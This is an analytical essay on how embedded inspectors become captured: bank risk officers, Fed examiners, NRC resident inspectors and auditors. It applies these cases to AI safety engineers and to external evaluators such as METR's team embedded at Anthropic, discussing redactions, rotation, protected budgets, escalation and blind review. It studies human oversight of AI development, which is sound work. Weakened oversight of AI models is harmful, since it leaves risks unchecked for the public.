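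Her lawyers say the agency finally understood that its case had never had merit. An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that all of its Wells Fargo cases were "warranted and fully supported". The retired judge suspected that the agency had expected to lose in the federal courts, which have become less receptive to this kind of in-house trial. The settlement is therefore little evidence about her conduct either way. The emails and her former colleagues' sworn testimony still exist, but no court has ever tested the OCC's conclusion that she knew how bad things were.

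### The people outside the business unit

Russ Anderson helped hide the problem, but the central staff also failed to see it clearly. The executive to whom she had a dotted-line reporting relationship until 2013 also knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year, and considered the number low for a bank of that size. Loughlin worried about sales pressure as early as 2012, yet in December 2014 he described the Community Bank's progress as a "good story". Two months later, the bank lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium. Internal audit, the third line, examined sales practices in 2014 and reported no problems.

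These people did not work for Tolstedt, but they relied on her unit for information and were used to leaving each business to run itself. Loughlin could persuade her but not give her orders. A head of safety at an AI company may be in a similar position if everything he knows about a model comes from the engineer embedded with its team. If that engineer is captured, the head of safety will be misinformed even though he hasn't been captured himself.

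Two comparisons inside the bank help show how much the reporting lines mattered. In the autumn of 2013, Russ Anderson's dotted line moved from the lower-ranking risk executive to Loughlin. Loughlin said she became more open afterwards, though never open enough. This is consistent with a stronger dotted line helping a little, but the Los Angeles Times began publishing articles about the bank's sales practices at about the same time, and they would have made anyone more careful.

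Her peers, the group risk officers in Wells Fargo's other businesses, also had a solid line to the head of their business, but Loughlin testified that they brought him problems sooner. If so, the arrangement does not by itself make people silent, and much depends on the officer and her boss. However, Loughlin had reason to blame her, since the OCC had also pursued him and he had agreed to pay $1.25 million. Her peers may also have had smaller problems to report. No 38-day hearing examined their conduct or that of thousands of risk officers at other banks, so the detailed evidence from scandals can't show how often such officers fail.

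Wells Fargo decided that the structure was at fault. In 2016 it moved 4,100 risk employees from the businesses to the central risk department, and it planned to move another 1,100 the following year. It also abolished its retail sales goals, which had been the reason for most of the misconduct. Any improvement since then could be due to either change.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

The risk staff of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare money, had to judge something that had not happened yet, whereas at Wells Fargo anyone could look up how many people the bank had dismissed. In early 2012 the office's London traders built enormous positions in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man behind these positions the London Whale.

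In February 2012, one of JPMorgan's risk gauges projected that its "whale" trades could lose $6.3 billion. A key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", and the bank eventually lost more than $6 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) gives this account, as summarised in ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. Subcommittee staff from both parties held more than 50 interviews and reviewed 90,000 documents. They concluded that the bank had brushed off internal warnings and misled regulators and investors.

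The manager reacted much like the colleague in the logging example who said that the tool kept crashing. When a result is alarming, the easiest explanation is that the instrument is broken, and sometimes it is. A gauge that had forecast disaster every month for a year would deserve little attention, even if it was right in the thirteenth month. One correct forecast is not enough to establish a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, so the close match between the forecast and the loss does not prove that the manager was unreasonable.

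Knowing what he did next would tell us more. Someone who honestly suspects a faulty gauge has a reason to get it checked quickly, because a real loss of that size would be a catastrophe for the bank, while someone who has come to share the traders' confidence will feel that the matter is closed. In the logging example, the equivalent of getting the gauge checked would have been asking for the crash reports.

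The word "garbage" does not show whether the manager feared the traders, agreed with them or made a mistake. The case is therefore better evidence of how easily an organisation can discard a warning than of capture.

### Controllers with two jobs

The companies in the research on business unit controllers were not chosen because of a scandal. Rouwelaar, Bots and De Loo (2017) describe two roles for a controller. In the support role, she helps the unit's managers find profitable plans, and she often sits on their management team. In the control role, she is responsible for the accuracy of the unit's financial reports and the soundness of its internal checks. Earlier research suggests that emphasizing one role can weaken the other. An embedded engineer who both helps build a product and judges its safety has much the same problem.

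A controller can help a unit's manager hide slack, a budget target that is easier than it needs to be. Suppose the manager expects a profit of $12 million, while headquarters knows only that it will probably be between $8 million and $12 million. If she gets a target of $9 million, she will almost certainly earn her bonus and can relax a little. Her controller has seen the order book and knows the target is too low.

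Indjejikian and Matějka (2006), in *Organizational slack in decentralized firms*, studied how controllers affect slack in large companies, measuring slack by how achievable managers' targets were. They started from an adverse selection model, in which one side can profit from knowing something the other does not, and their findings on slack were consistent with it. In this model, headquarters sets easy targets partly because it can't tell a cautious forecast from a dishonest one. Slack should therefore be lower when the controller keeps headquarters well informed than when the controller mainly serves the unit.

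A simple remedy would be to tell controllers that their duty to headquarters comes first. *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers* (Maas and Matějka, 2009) examined whether this has side effects, using interviews and a survey of 134 controllers. Controllers whose duty to headquarters received more emphasis reported more role conflict, meaning that people expected incompatible things of them, and were less sure what their job was. Both the conflict and the uncertainty were related to more misreporting of data in the unit.

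This result, which Maas and Matějka had predicted, counts against the idea that a safety engineer will report more honestly if her company just reminds her that she really works for the head of safety. The reminder could backfire because the engineer still shares an office with the product team and needs its help to run her tests. If her colleagues start to think of her as an informer, they may tell her less, and she may let small things pass to win back their trust.

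The survey can't show whether the emphasis on a controller's duty to headquarters came before the misreporting or after it. Headquarters may stress that duty in units it already suspects of manipulating their figures. Controllers also had to describe misreporting in their own units, and some will have been more candid than others.

Even if the survey's causal explanation is right, the harm could be small. As an invented example, if one standard deviation more emphasis on headquarters raises role conflict by 0.3 standard deviations, and one standard deviation more role conflict raises misreporting by 0.3, then the emphasis raises misreporting by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09 standard deviations. If uncertainty about the job adds as much again, the total is 0.18. The emphasis would still reduce misreporting overall if it also directly deterred it by 0.2 standard deviations or more.

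Most importantly, these controllers kept both jobs. The study is a warning to companies that leave an engineer in the product team with the same building work and merely add a stronger duty to the centre. It offers much less evidence about giving the judging work to somebody else, because a person with only one of the two jobs faces less conflict.

Bringing controllers into a unit's decisions, or taking them out, may affect some differently from others. In an experiment with 136 management accountants, Hartmann (2010) tested whether controllers who take part in a unit's decisions are more likely to give in to pressure to create budget slack. The effect of taking part depended on how Machiavellian the accountants were, that is, how willing they were to manipulate others for their own ends. A company that compares only the averages for its embedded and central staff could miss such a difference.

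### Records and judgements

Somebody can usually check the answer in accounting, which is a great advantage over AI safety. A bank can phone a customer to ask whether she wanted the credit card, or send people into branches posing as customers, and neither check depends on the risk officer's honesty. Several colleagues testified that Russ Anderson had resisted the idea of using these "mystery shoppers", although she said she had been very excited about it. After the scandal, Wells Fargo began using them as part of a programme of 15,000 to 20,000 site visits a year.

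Even records can be misleading when employees know what the bank measures. Wells Fargo tracked the share of new accounts that were funded, which rose from below 80% in 2012 to above 95% in 2016. Part of this rise was probably a real improvement, but some employees had learned to move money into the accounts themselves. PwC's estimate of 1.9 million unauthorised accounts includes about a million that may have been funded this way.

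As the comparison with Gujarat's auditors showed, a colleague can repeat a safety engineer's test runs but can't check in the same way whether the result should delay a launch. JPMorgan's risk manager also had to judge what might happen later, but he found out within months, whereas a safety engineer may never find out.

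## Do inspectors who are paid from outside also soften?

A resident inspector works beside the people she checks, often for years, but a regulator pays and promotes her. If resident inspectors stay as strict as inspectors who only visit, most capture probably comes from the host's control over careers, and an AI company could prevent much of it by having safety staff report to someone outside the product team. If resident inspectors soften anyway, something other than the host's control over careers must be causing it.

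When an inspector is paid from outside, the host has no control over her review (*λ* = 0 in the reporting rule), so by that rule she should report anything that troubles her. But she may still hold back because she has come to identify with her hosts or because she needs them for information. A bank that dislikes her can answer every question slowly and through a lawyer. She may also hope to work there one day for more money, or her own superiors may not want a fight.

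### What David Beim found at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, commissioned David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to study its culture. Beim interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the culture was the greatest obstacle to good supervision, according to a ProPublica article that PropertyCasualty360 (2014) reprinted.

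Examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process". Bloomberg News, which quotes this line from Beim's report, says he also found "excessive deference" and a reluctance to press banks to change. The examiners' belief is reasonable up to a point, because people tell more to someone they like. But an examiner who stays polite in order to learn about problems may then avoid raising them in order to stay on good terms. That would be goal displacement, which can happen even when the bank has no control over her pay.

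Beim also found that examiners feared contradicting their own bosses, who pushed for a consensus that weakened findings. A need for consensus can make an agency lenient even if none of its examiners is. Suppose five examiners must all agree before a finding goes to the bank, and each, like the outside reviewer in the first section, has an 80% chance of backing a sound finding and a 30% chance of backing an unsound one. If they decide independently, only 33% of sound findings (0.8⁵) and 0.2% of unsound ones reach the bank. Real colleagues influence each other, so more would get through, but the agency's threshold would still be far higher than any examiner's.

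These findings come from interviews, and Beim did not compare examiners' verdicts with anyone else's. He recommended hiring experts who were unafraid to speak up. Fortune (2014) reported that the New York Fed followed his advice by hiring hundreds of examiners to station at individual banks. Stationing examiners at a bank could make them less deferential, even though it moves them closer to the bank, because an examiner who doesn't understand a bank's business has to take its word, as NASA's safety representatives did with the foam analysis.

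### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

One of the new experts was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of compliance experience. ProPublica reported that the New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and fired her after seven months. She had concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said the Fed fired her because she would not back down.

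Segarra had secretly recorded 46 hours of audio. In one conversation quoted by ThinkAdvisor's *'Regulatory Capture' by Wall Street Caught on Tape?* (2014), the head of the Fed's Goldman team told her it had "lost confidence in [her] ability to not substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's". That is a strange complaint about an inspector, although any organisation has to settle disagreements among its staff.

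The New York Fed (2014) replied that it "categorically rejects the allegations being made about the integrity of its supervision". Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that Segarra had unsuccessfully interviewed for jobs there in 2007, 2008 and 2009, according to Tully (2014). The bank presumably meant to suggest that she held a grudge. But if hoping for a job at the bank made examiners lenient, someone who had interviewed there three times would likely have been lenient, and Segarra was the strictest examiner there. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether she was right about Goldman, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015.

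Dudley and Beim testified at a U.S. Senate hearing in November 2014 (*Senate Hearing 113-570*). Dudley disclosed that a committee that included senior Federal Reserve officials had reviewed Segarra's finding and overturned it. Examiners stationed at some of the other large banks had endorsed the finding, according to Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman*. Dudley described the committee as part of an effort to raise standards by comparing banks' practices. Such a committee is useful because an examiner who sees only Goldman can't know how it compares with its rivals, but if every bank's policy is weak, the comparison will make a weak policy look normal.

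Segarra and the examiners who agreed with her were not captured, but they were overruled. The people who sat beside bankers every day accepted the finding, and officials further away rejected it. Daily contact is therefore a poor explanation for the leniency in this case, if it was leniency.

Her dismissal could still affect what other examiners report. For an examiner, *λ* in the reporting rule becomes the chance that her superiors will side with the bank and punish her. She can therefore face the same choice as an engineer whose product manager partly controls her review, even though the bank has no say in the examiner's review.

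ProPublica reported that Beim told the senators the recordings "illustrated in Technicolor" the problems he had found five years earlier. The Federal Reserve started two reviews, partly in response to concerns about examiners' independence.

### The same bank under two supervisors

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares federal and state supervisors' ratings of the same banks, which is much better evidence of how strict supervisors are in general than a dispute about one examiner. Many American banks hold a state charter, and federal and state supervisors take turns examining them on a schedule that doesn't depend on how the banks are doing. Both rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest.

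Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. When federal supervisors were in charge, banks reported worse loans and held more capital, so the difference affected banks' behavior as well as their ratings.

Better knowledge of local banks is a poor explanation for state supervisors' leniency. If that were the reason, the leniency should have done little harm, but Agarwal and colleagues found that more lenient supervision went with higher failure rates and with banks repaying less of their government aid. These comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the rotation, because states differ in many other ways.

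The researchers found no support for the idea that state supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of jobs there. State supervisors weighed local economic conditions differently and, to some extent, had fewer resources. An official who worries that a downgrade will reduce lending in a struggling town is thinking about the public as well as the bank, so this is not clearly capture. State agencies also have a reason to be lenient that individual examiners don't, because the agencies are funded largely by fees from the banks they charter, and a dissatisfied bank can switch to a national charter.

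These supervisors visited banks but weren't stationed in them, so the study doesn't show how working beside bankers for years would affect them. Other evidence suggests that being nearby makes supervision stricter. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied banks after a federal regulator closed the field offices that supervised them. The banks paid out more cash, took on more debt relative to their capital and became more likely to fail. The closures presumably weakened some friendships between examiners and bankers, but they also left examiners knowing less about what the banks were doing.

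### Seven years at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They have offices on site and can watch work unannounced. Like the Forest Service, the NRC has long worried that its staff will adopt the views of the people they work among, and it limits an inspector to seven years at one site.

The NRC also restricts its inspectors' ties to the industry. Inspectors and their spouses may not own shares in companies that run nuclear plants. Federal law bars an inspector from working on a matter that affects a company she is negotiating a job with. Under ethics rules, she should seek clearance if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt her impartiality, and a close friendship with someone at the plant can be grounds for such doubt. An inspector in a small town will still meet the plant's engineers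 at church and at her children's football matches.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the seven-year limit keeps inspectors strict. A researcher could use the NRC's records to compare what new inspectors report in their first year with what their predecessors reported in their last. The limit forces at least 15 such changes a year, since about 54 sites have two inspectors each. New inspectors might raise more false alarms, but the NRC grades findings by their importance to safety, so the researcher could check whether the extra findings were serious.

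The best-known failure under this system happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Congressional auditors concluded in 2004 that resident inspectors and regional officials had known of signs of a leak but had not recognised how serious they were. The inspectors may have grown used to seeing acid deposits, or they may not have known how badly boric acid could corrode steel.

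The clearest sign of leniency was at NRC headquarters. Before anyone knew about the hole, NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut by the end of 2001 so that its owner could look for cracks. The agency let it run until mid-February, and its inspector general found that it did so in large part to spare the owner the cost of shutting down earlier. The NRC's chairman rejected that finding. If the inspector general was right, the leniency again occurred several levels above the inspectors who worked beside the plant's staff.

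### Six METR employees at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators lasting access to the company and cited as the precedent supervisors who work among a bank's employees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the evaluation group that Joe Benton had joined.

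*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The evaluators are therefore embedded in much the same way as the engineer in the logging example, except that Anthropic doesn't pay them.

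METR gets most of its funding from donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic decides whether something falls into a category. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

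| | New York Fed examiner | NRC resident inspector | METR team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The New York Fed | The NRC | METR, mainly from donations |
| Who can end the access | The regulator | The regulator | METR or Anthropic |
| What the public sees | Very little, since examination results are secret | Most inspection reports | METR's reports, with redactions |
| What can follow from a finding | A lower rating or an order to change | A fine or a shutdown | Publicity |

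Anthropic's arrangement compares well with bank supervision on publication, but the first results revealed less than the October terms might suggest. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". This is much broader than a few narrow categories, though the two descriptions may refer to different agreements. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk.

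A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

The redactions also make it harder to tell capture from persuasion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. METR had seen extensive non-public data and may have had excellent reasons to agree, but someone who can't see those data has no way to check.

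### How independent is METR?

A month before the terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to refuse the audit.

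Gyges also objected that free tokens are worth money, and that $10 million of METR's funding came from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. Anthropic could also revoke any authority METR had, whereas a bank can't expel an examiner it dislikes. Gyges preferred not to call this capture because, in Gyges's view, METR had never been independent enough to be captured.

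The objection about funding is the weakest of these. The money passed through two organisations, and there is no evidence that anyone attached conditions to it. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer. Anthropic doesn't control any evaluator's salary, but it controls whether METR can do this work at all, so the evaluators' employer, rather than the evaluators themselves, depends on Anthropic.

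METR has come close to conceding this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected how it designed the process and some of its judgement calls. It also said it had held back some unflattering claims. Holding back claims to protect a relationship would be capture if it became a habit. No embedded engineer or risk officer described so far has been as candid while still in the job.

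However, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times. Reviewing an earlier risk report that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review, publishing both versions with a list of the differences so readers can see what changed its mind. In November METR wrote that it was plausible Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which a thoroughly captured evaluator would probably not have written.

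These disagreements don't show how METR will behave after eighteen months in Anthropic's offices. The May review came before the placement and the November ones within weeks of its announcement, so they are most useful as a baseline for later reviews. That comparison will be difficult if the tests keep changing. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, an AI company in early talks with Anthropic about similar work, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

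Anton Leicht, in an essay arguing for embedded evaluators, sees their familiarity with the labs as an advantage. If officials from a security agency sat down with a lab's safety team, he writes, the team would get up and leave. He accepts that the same familiarity makes evaluators less adversarial. He thinks this is a much bigger problem while the labs choose whether to admit them, and that evaluators could be tougher once the government required the labs to let them in. Even then he expects what he calls "social capture" to remain a risk, and he suggests rotating evaluators and having more organisations do the work.

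*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by a METR staff member, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. If companies published the evidence, a captured evaluator would also do less damage, because others could read the same material and disagree. The redactions in November instead withheld some of the evidence.

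### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would answer the complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. As of 4 December 2026 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

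With a legal right of entry, evaluators could continue an inspection even if the host wanted to end it, but they would then have superiors in a government department. At the New York Fed and the NRC, the leniency that investigators documented best came from the inspectors' superiors. An official who wants American companies to stay ahead of China might overrule an evaluator as readily as a product manager would. The evaluator would at least have a protected job and, if the law required publication, a public record of her objection.

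### What is left when the host doesn't pay?

The Gujarat trial suggests that a lot of false reporting depends on who chooses, pays and checks the inspector, but a significant amount has other causes. State and federal bank supervisors both worked for governments, yet they rated the same banks differently, so at least one of them was responding to something other than the bank's control over the supervisor's staff.

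Hopes of a later job seem to explain little of the softening, at least in the one study of the question. There is better evidence for the influence of inspectors' own superiors and of their agencies' dependence on the firms. The effect of identification is the hardest to judge. Research on auditors gives good reason to expect it in resident inspectors too, but none of the evidence from banks, nuclear plants or METR separates it from the effects of needing information or fearing one's boss. Identification could double or halve an inspector's objections without anyone having noticed, because regulators have rarely asked a second inspector to judge what a long-serving resident has passed.

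Moving decisions about a safety engineer's pay and promotion out of an AI company's product team would probably stop most cases where she knowingly hides problems to please the product manager. But she would then fear displeasing the head of safety. If he dislikes late objections as much as the product manager did, she will learn that within a launch or two.

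## Which safeguards reduce capture, and what do they cost?

A company that wants to protect its embedded engineer from capture will probably begin by letting the central safety function decide her pay and promotion while she still sits with the model team. In the reporting rule, this lowers *λ*, the product manager's share of control over her career. The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that such a change helps, although the auditors there also faced back-checks. The change does little about friendships, shared deadlines or a head of safety who also wants the launch.

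### Google's reliability engineers

Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep its online services working, have long reported through a separate SRE organisation. Google's *Communication and Collaboration in SRE* describes them as owing allegiance to "at least two masters", the developers whose service they look after and the SRE organisation. The introduction to a talk published by IT Revolution describes thousands of SREs in one organisation that Google deliberately keeps outside its product organisations.

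SREs can also hand work back. Google caps their operational work, such as dealing with faults, at half their time. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that if a service needs more, its product developers take over bugs and on-call shifts until the load falls back to 50%. In an interview published by O'Reilly, a manager described a stronger threat that he used "all the time". SREs can transfer freely, so they will leave a badly built system, and when too few remain, he returns the whole job to its developers.

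The threat of withdrawal works because developers don't want to be woken at night. But a product team might welcome losing its safety engineer, because she can delay its work. She would have similar power only if the company refused to release any model without a safety review, because withdrawing her would then stop the launch.

Reliability is also much easier to measure than safety. Google's teams agree on a reliability target for each service, and a 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If a service uses up this "error budget", the team stops releasing new features until the service meets its target again. There is no comparable measure of dangerous behaviour in an AI model. Accounts of site reliability engineering also come mostly from Google and its admirers, who explain how the system should work but don't test whether reliability engineers judge a service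 more strictly than its developers do.

The main drawback of a separate reporting line is the management time it takes. A head of safety who reads two files a month from each of 15 engineers, at three hours a file, spends 90 hours a month reading, more than half his working time. If he doesn't read the files, he will have to ask the product managers how his engineers are doing, which gives those managers their influence back. With six engineers, the reading takes 36 hours a month.

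### Moving people on

Rotation weakens an engineer's loyalty to the product team and her wish to defend her own earlier verdicts. It also makes a colleague's favours less valuable, because there is less time to return them.

The best evidence comes from auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner who leads the audit of a listed American company to hand over to another after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied a similar rule in China, where they could see how often auditors made companies correct their accounts before publication. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a new reviewer, but also in the old partner's last year. A partner who knows that a successor will soon review the files has a good reason to fix problems first, so part of the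 benefit may come from announcing the date in advance.

American data are less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used records from the US audit regulator and found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner improved it. Audit firms work hard to smooth the handover, which might hide both the harm and the benefit of changing partners. Audit partners also have their own firm's support and do not sit with the client all year, so an embedded safety engineer may lose independence faster. A strict time limit would be hard to justify from these two studies alone, and the harm it would do depends on how many qualified people a company has. At Boeing, the expert panel whose review the FAA published heard that experienced designated engineers were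 leaving without being replaced, despite incentive pay meant to keep them.

### Giving the judging work to somebody else

An engineer who assesses a filter she built has a stake in the result, even if she feels no loyalty to the team. Giving the assessment to a colleague removes that stake. It also protects unmeasured work such as searching for hazards, because launch tasks no longer compete with it for the same person's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended separating tasks for this reason. The survey of business unit controllers also suggests that splitting the jobs would help, but doesn't prove it.

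A safety judge who never builds anything will eventually have to take the builders' word for how the system works. A company can limit this problem by keeping the judges' decisions separate from the builders' while still letting the two groups talk freely. The FAA panel similarly asked Boeing to make clear that designated engineers could mentor colleagues and help them prepare a case for compliance without this counting as undue influence. A safety judge could likewise advise on a filter's design if someone else decides whether the filter is good enough.

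### Money the product team can't cut

A protected budget prevents a host team from underfunding safety work or cutting funds to quietly punish an engineer who objects.

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to own the technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. NASA's first version, in 2005, gave the authority to individual engineers who held warrants from the agency's chief engineer. Michael Griffin, who became administrator that year, soon revised it so that the authority was exercised through the directors of NASA's field centres and their ordinary engineering departments, with parallel lines of authority for safety and for crew health.

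The revision brought the authority closer to the engineers, a closeness that the safety staff on Columbia had badly lacked. It also gave centre directors more influence, and their centres depend on the programmes for much of their work. No study seems to have compared the decisions made under the two versions.

A safety budget also needs protection from the people above the host team. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got it and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The drawback of a reserved budget is that computing power kept for safety tests may sit idle between launches while researchers queue for it. A company could lend out the idle part, as long as the safety team can take it back within a day without asking the borrower.

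### A way past the product manager

In June 2006, NASA's managers met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both recorded that they opposed launching because foam might still break off from parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. The two men did not appeal, since the crew could wait at the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery landed safely. Even when the objector loses, a right to escalate can make both the objection and the person who overruled it known, as it did here.

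A safeguard does little good if using it ruins an engineer's career. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 therefore forbids supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with designated engineers, and supervisors who do so can personally face a civil penalty. Interference includes conduct such as harassment or threats intended to sway an engineer. It also includes giving her other duties that conflict with her certification work, so Congress treated a badly designed job as a form of pressure. The law protects engineers much less well against a mildly disappointing review six months later, which is what the two engineers in the dispute over the 777 and 787 say they received.

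Escalation can also make colleagues trust an engineer less. The FAA panel found that agency staff were on good terms with Boeing's designated engineers and sometimes asked them about matters outside their delegated work, such as suppliers and quality control. The panel told the agency to stop. If colleagues suspect an engineer of reporting on the whole team, they will soon stop telling her about problems she should report.

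This kind of protection lowers the career loss *λL*, perhaps to zero. But an engineer who sincerely thinks the four logging transcripts are harmless still has no reason to escalate them.

### A second reader who hasn't seen the verdict

Blind second review is the only one of these safeguards that directly tests whether embedded staff's judgement has shifted. If the second reviewer knows the first reviewer's conclusion, they can repeat the same mistake. In 2004, for example, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other examiners confirmed the match, knowing that a respected colleague had already made it.

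In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of fingerprints and said it was the pair the FBI had famously matched by mistake. Each examiner had actually declared their pair a match in a real case about five years earlier. This time one said the prints matched, three said they didn't, and one couldn't decide. Five people are very few, and the false story was a strong hint. But the prints had not changed, so the experiment shows how much an expert's verdict can depend on what she has heard. It also shows that a company can test for this by slipping old files back into someone's work.

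Using a second reader takes up that person's time, causes some irritation, and adds the work of putting enough context into each file for a stranger to judge it fairly.

### What the companies' own rules provide

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. Staff comment on the report first. Once both officials approve it, they send the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. An engineer's objection can therefore reach the directors, but usually after the decision. The board and the trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

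Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who receives these reports must not answer to the scaling officer. The board gets a quarterly update. A revised reporting policy also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to Anthropic (2026). This helps employees who are unsure of their evidence and might never file a formal complaint. The company also promises to show the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, some of whom may notice problems that an embedded colleague no longer sees. Its yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound.

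Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also lets individual employees take safety concerns to the compliance team, either openly or anonymously. Compliance can pass a concern to senior leaders, the advisory group or the board committee. It mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information to decide, and OpenAI does not treat this as a formal investigation.

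OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exception is necessary, or nobody who had raised a concern could get a bad review. But it also covers the most likely form of punishment, which is a bad review. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, compliance may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after it closes the case. That is too early to find much if the next performance review is four months away.

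### What Europe and California ask for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced models, comes closest to prescribing a reporting structure. Companies can follow the code to meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the chapter, the heads of research and product are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not also be responsible for research or product development, supports and monitors the risk work. Someone else gives the board assurance that the system works. A company that follows this pattern, with a board-level body to oversee it, counts as having met the requirement.

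Mia Glaese could not be the monitoring executive under that pattern because she is responsible for both research and safety at OpenAI. OpenAI could give the role to someone else or comply in another way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the European code and Californian law, describes the allocation of responsibility only in general terms, and that passage does not name a monitoring executive.

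Companies that sign the code also promise to provide suitable staff, money, information and computing power for risk work, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of such a culture include incentives and independence that encourage unbiased assessment, and anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns. Boeing's surveys show the weakness of the survey example, since captured staff would also feel comfortable raising concerns. Another example is not retaliating, even through "negative evaluations", against people who tell the authorities about serious risks. That wording doesn't cover an engineer who told only her product manager.

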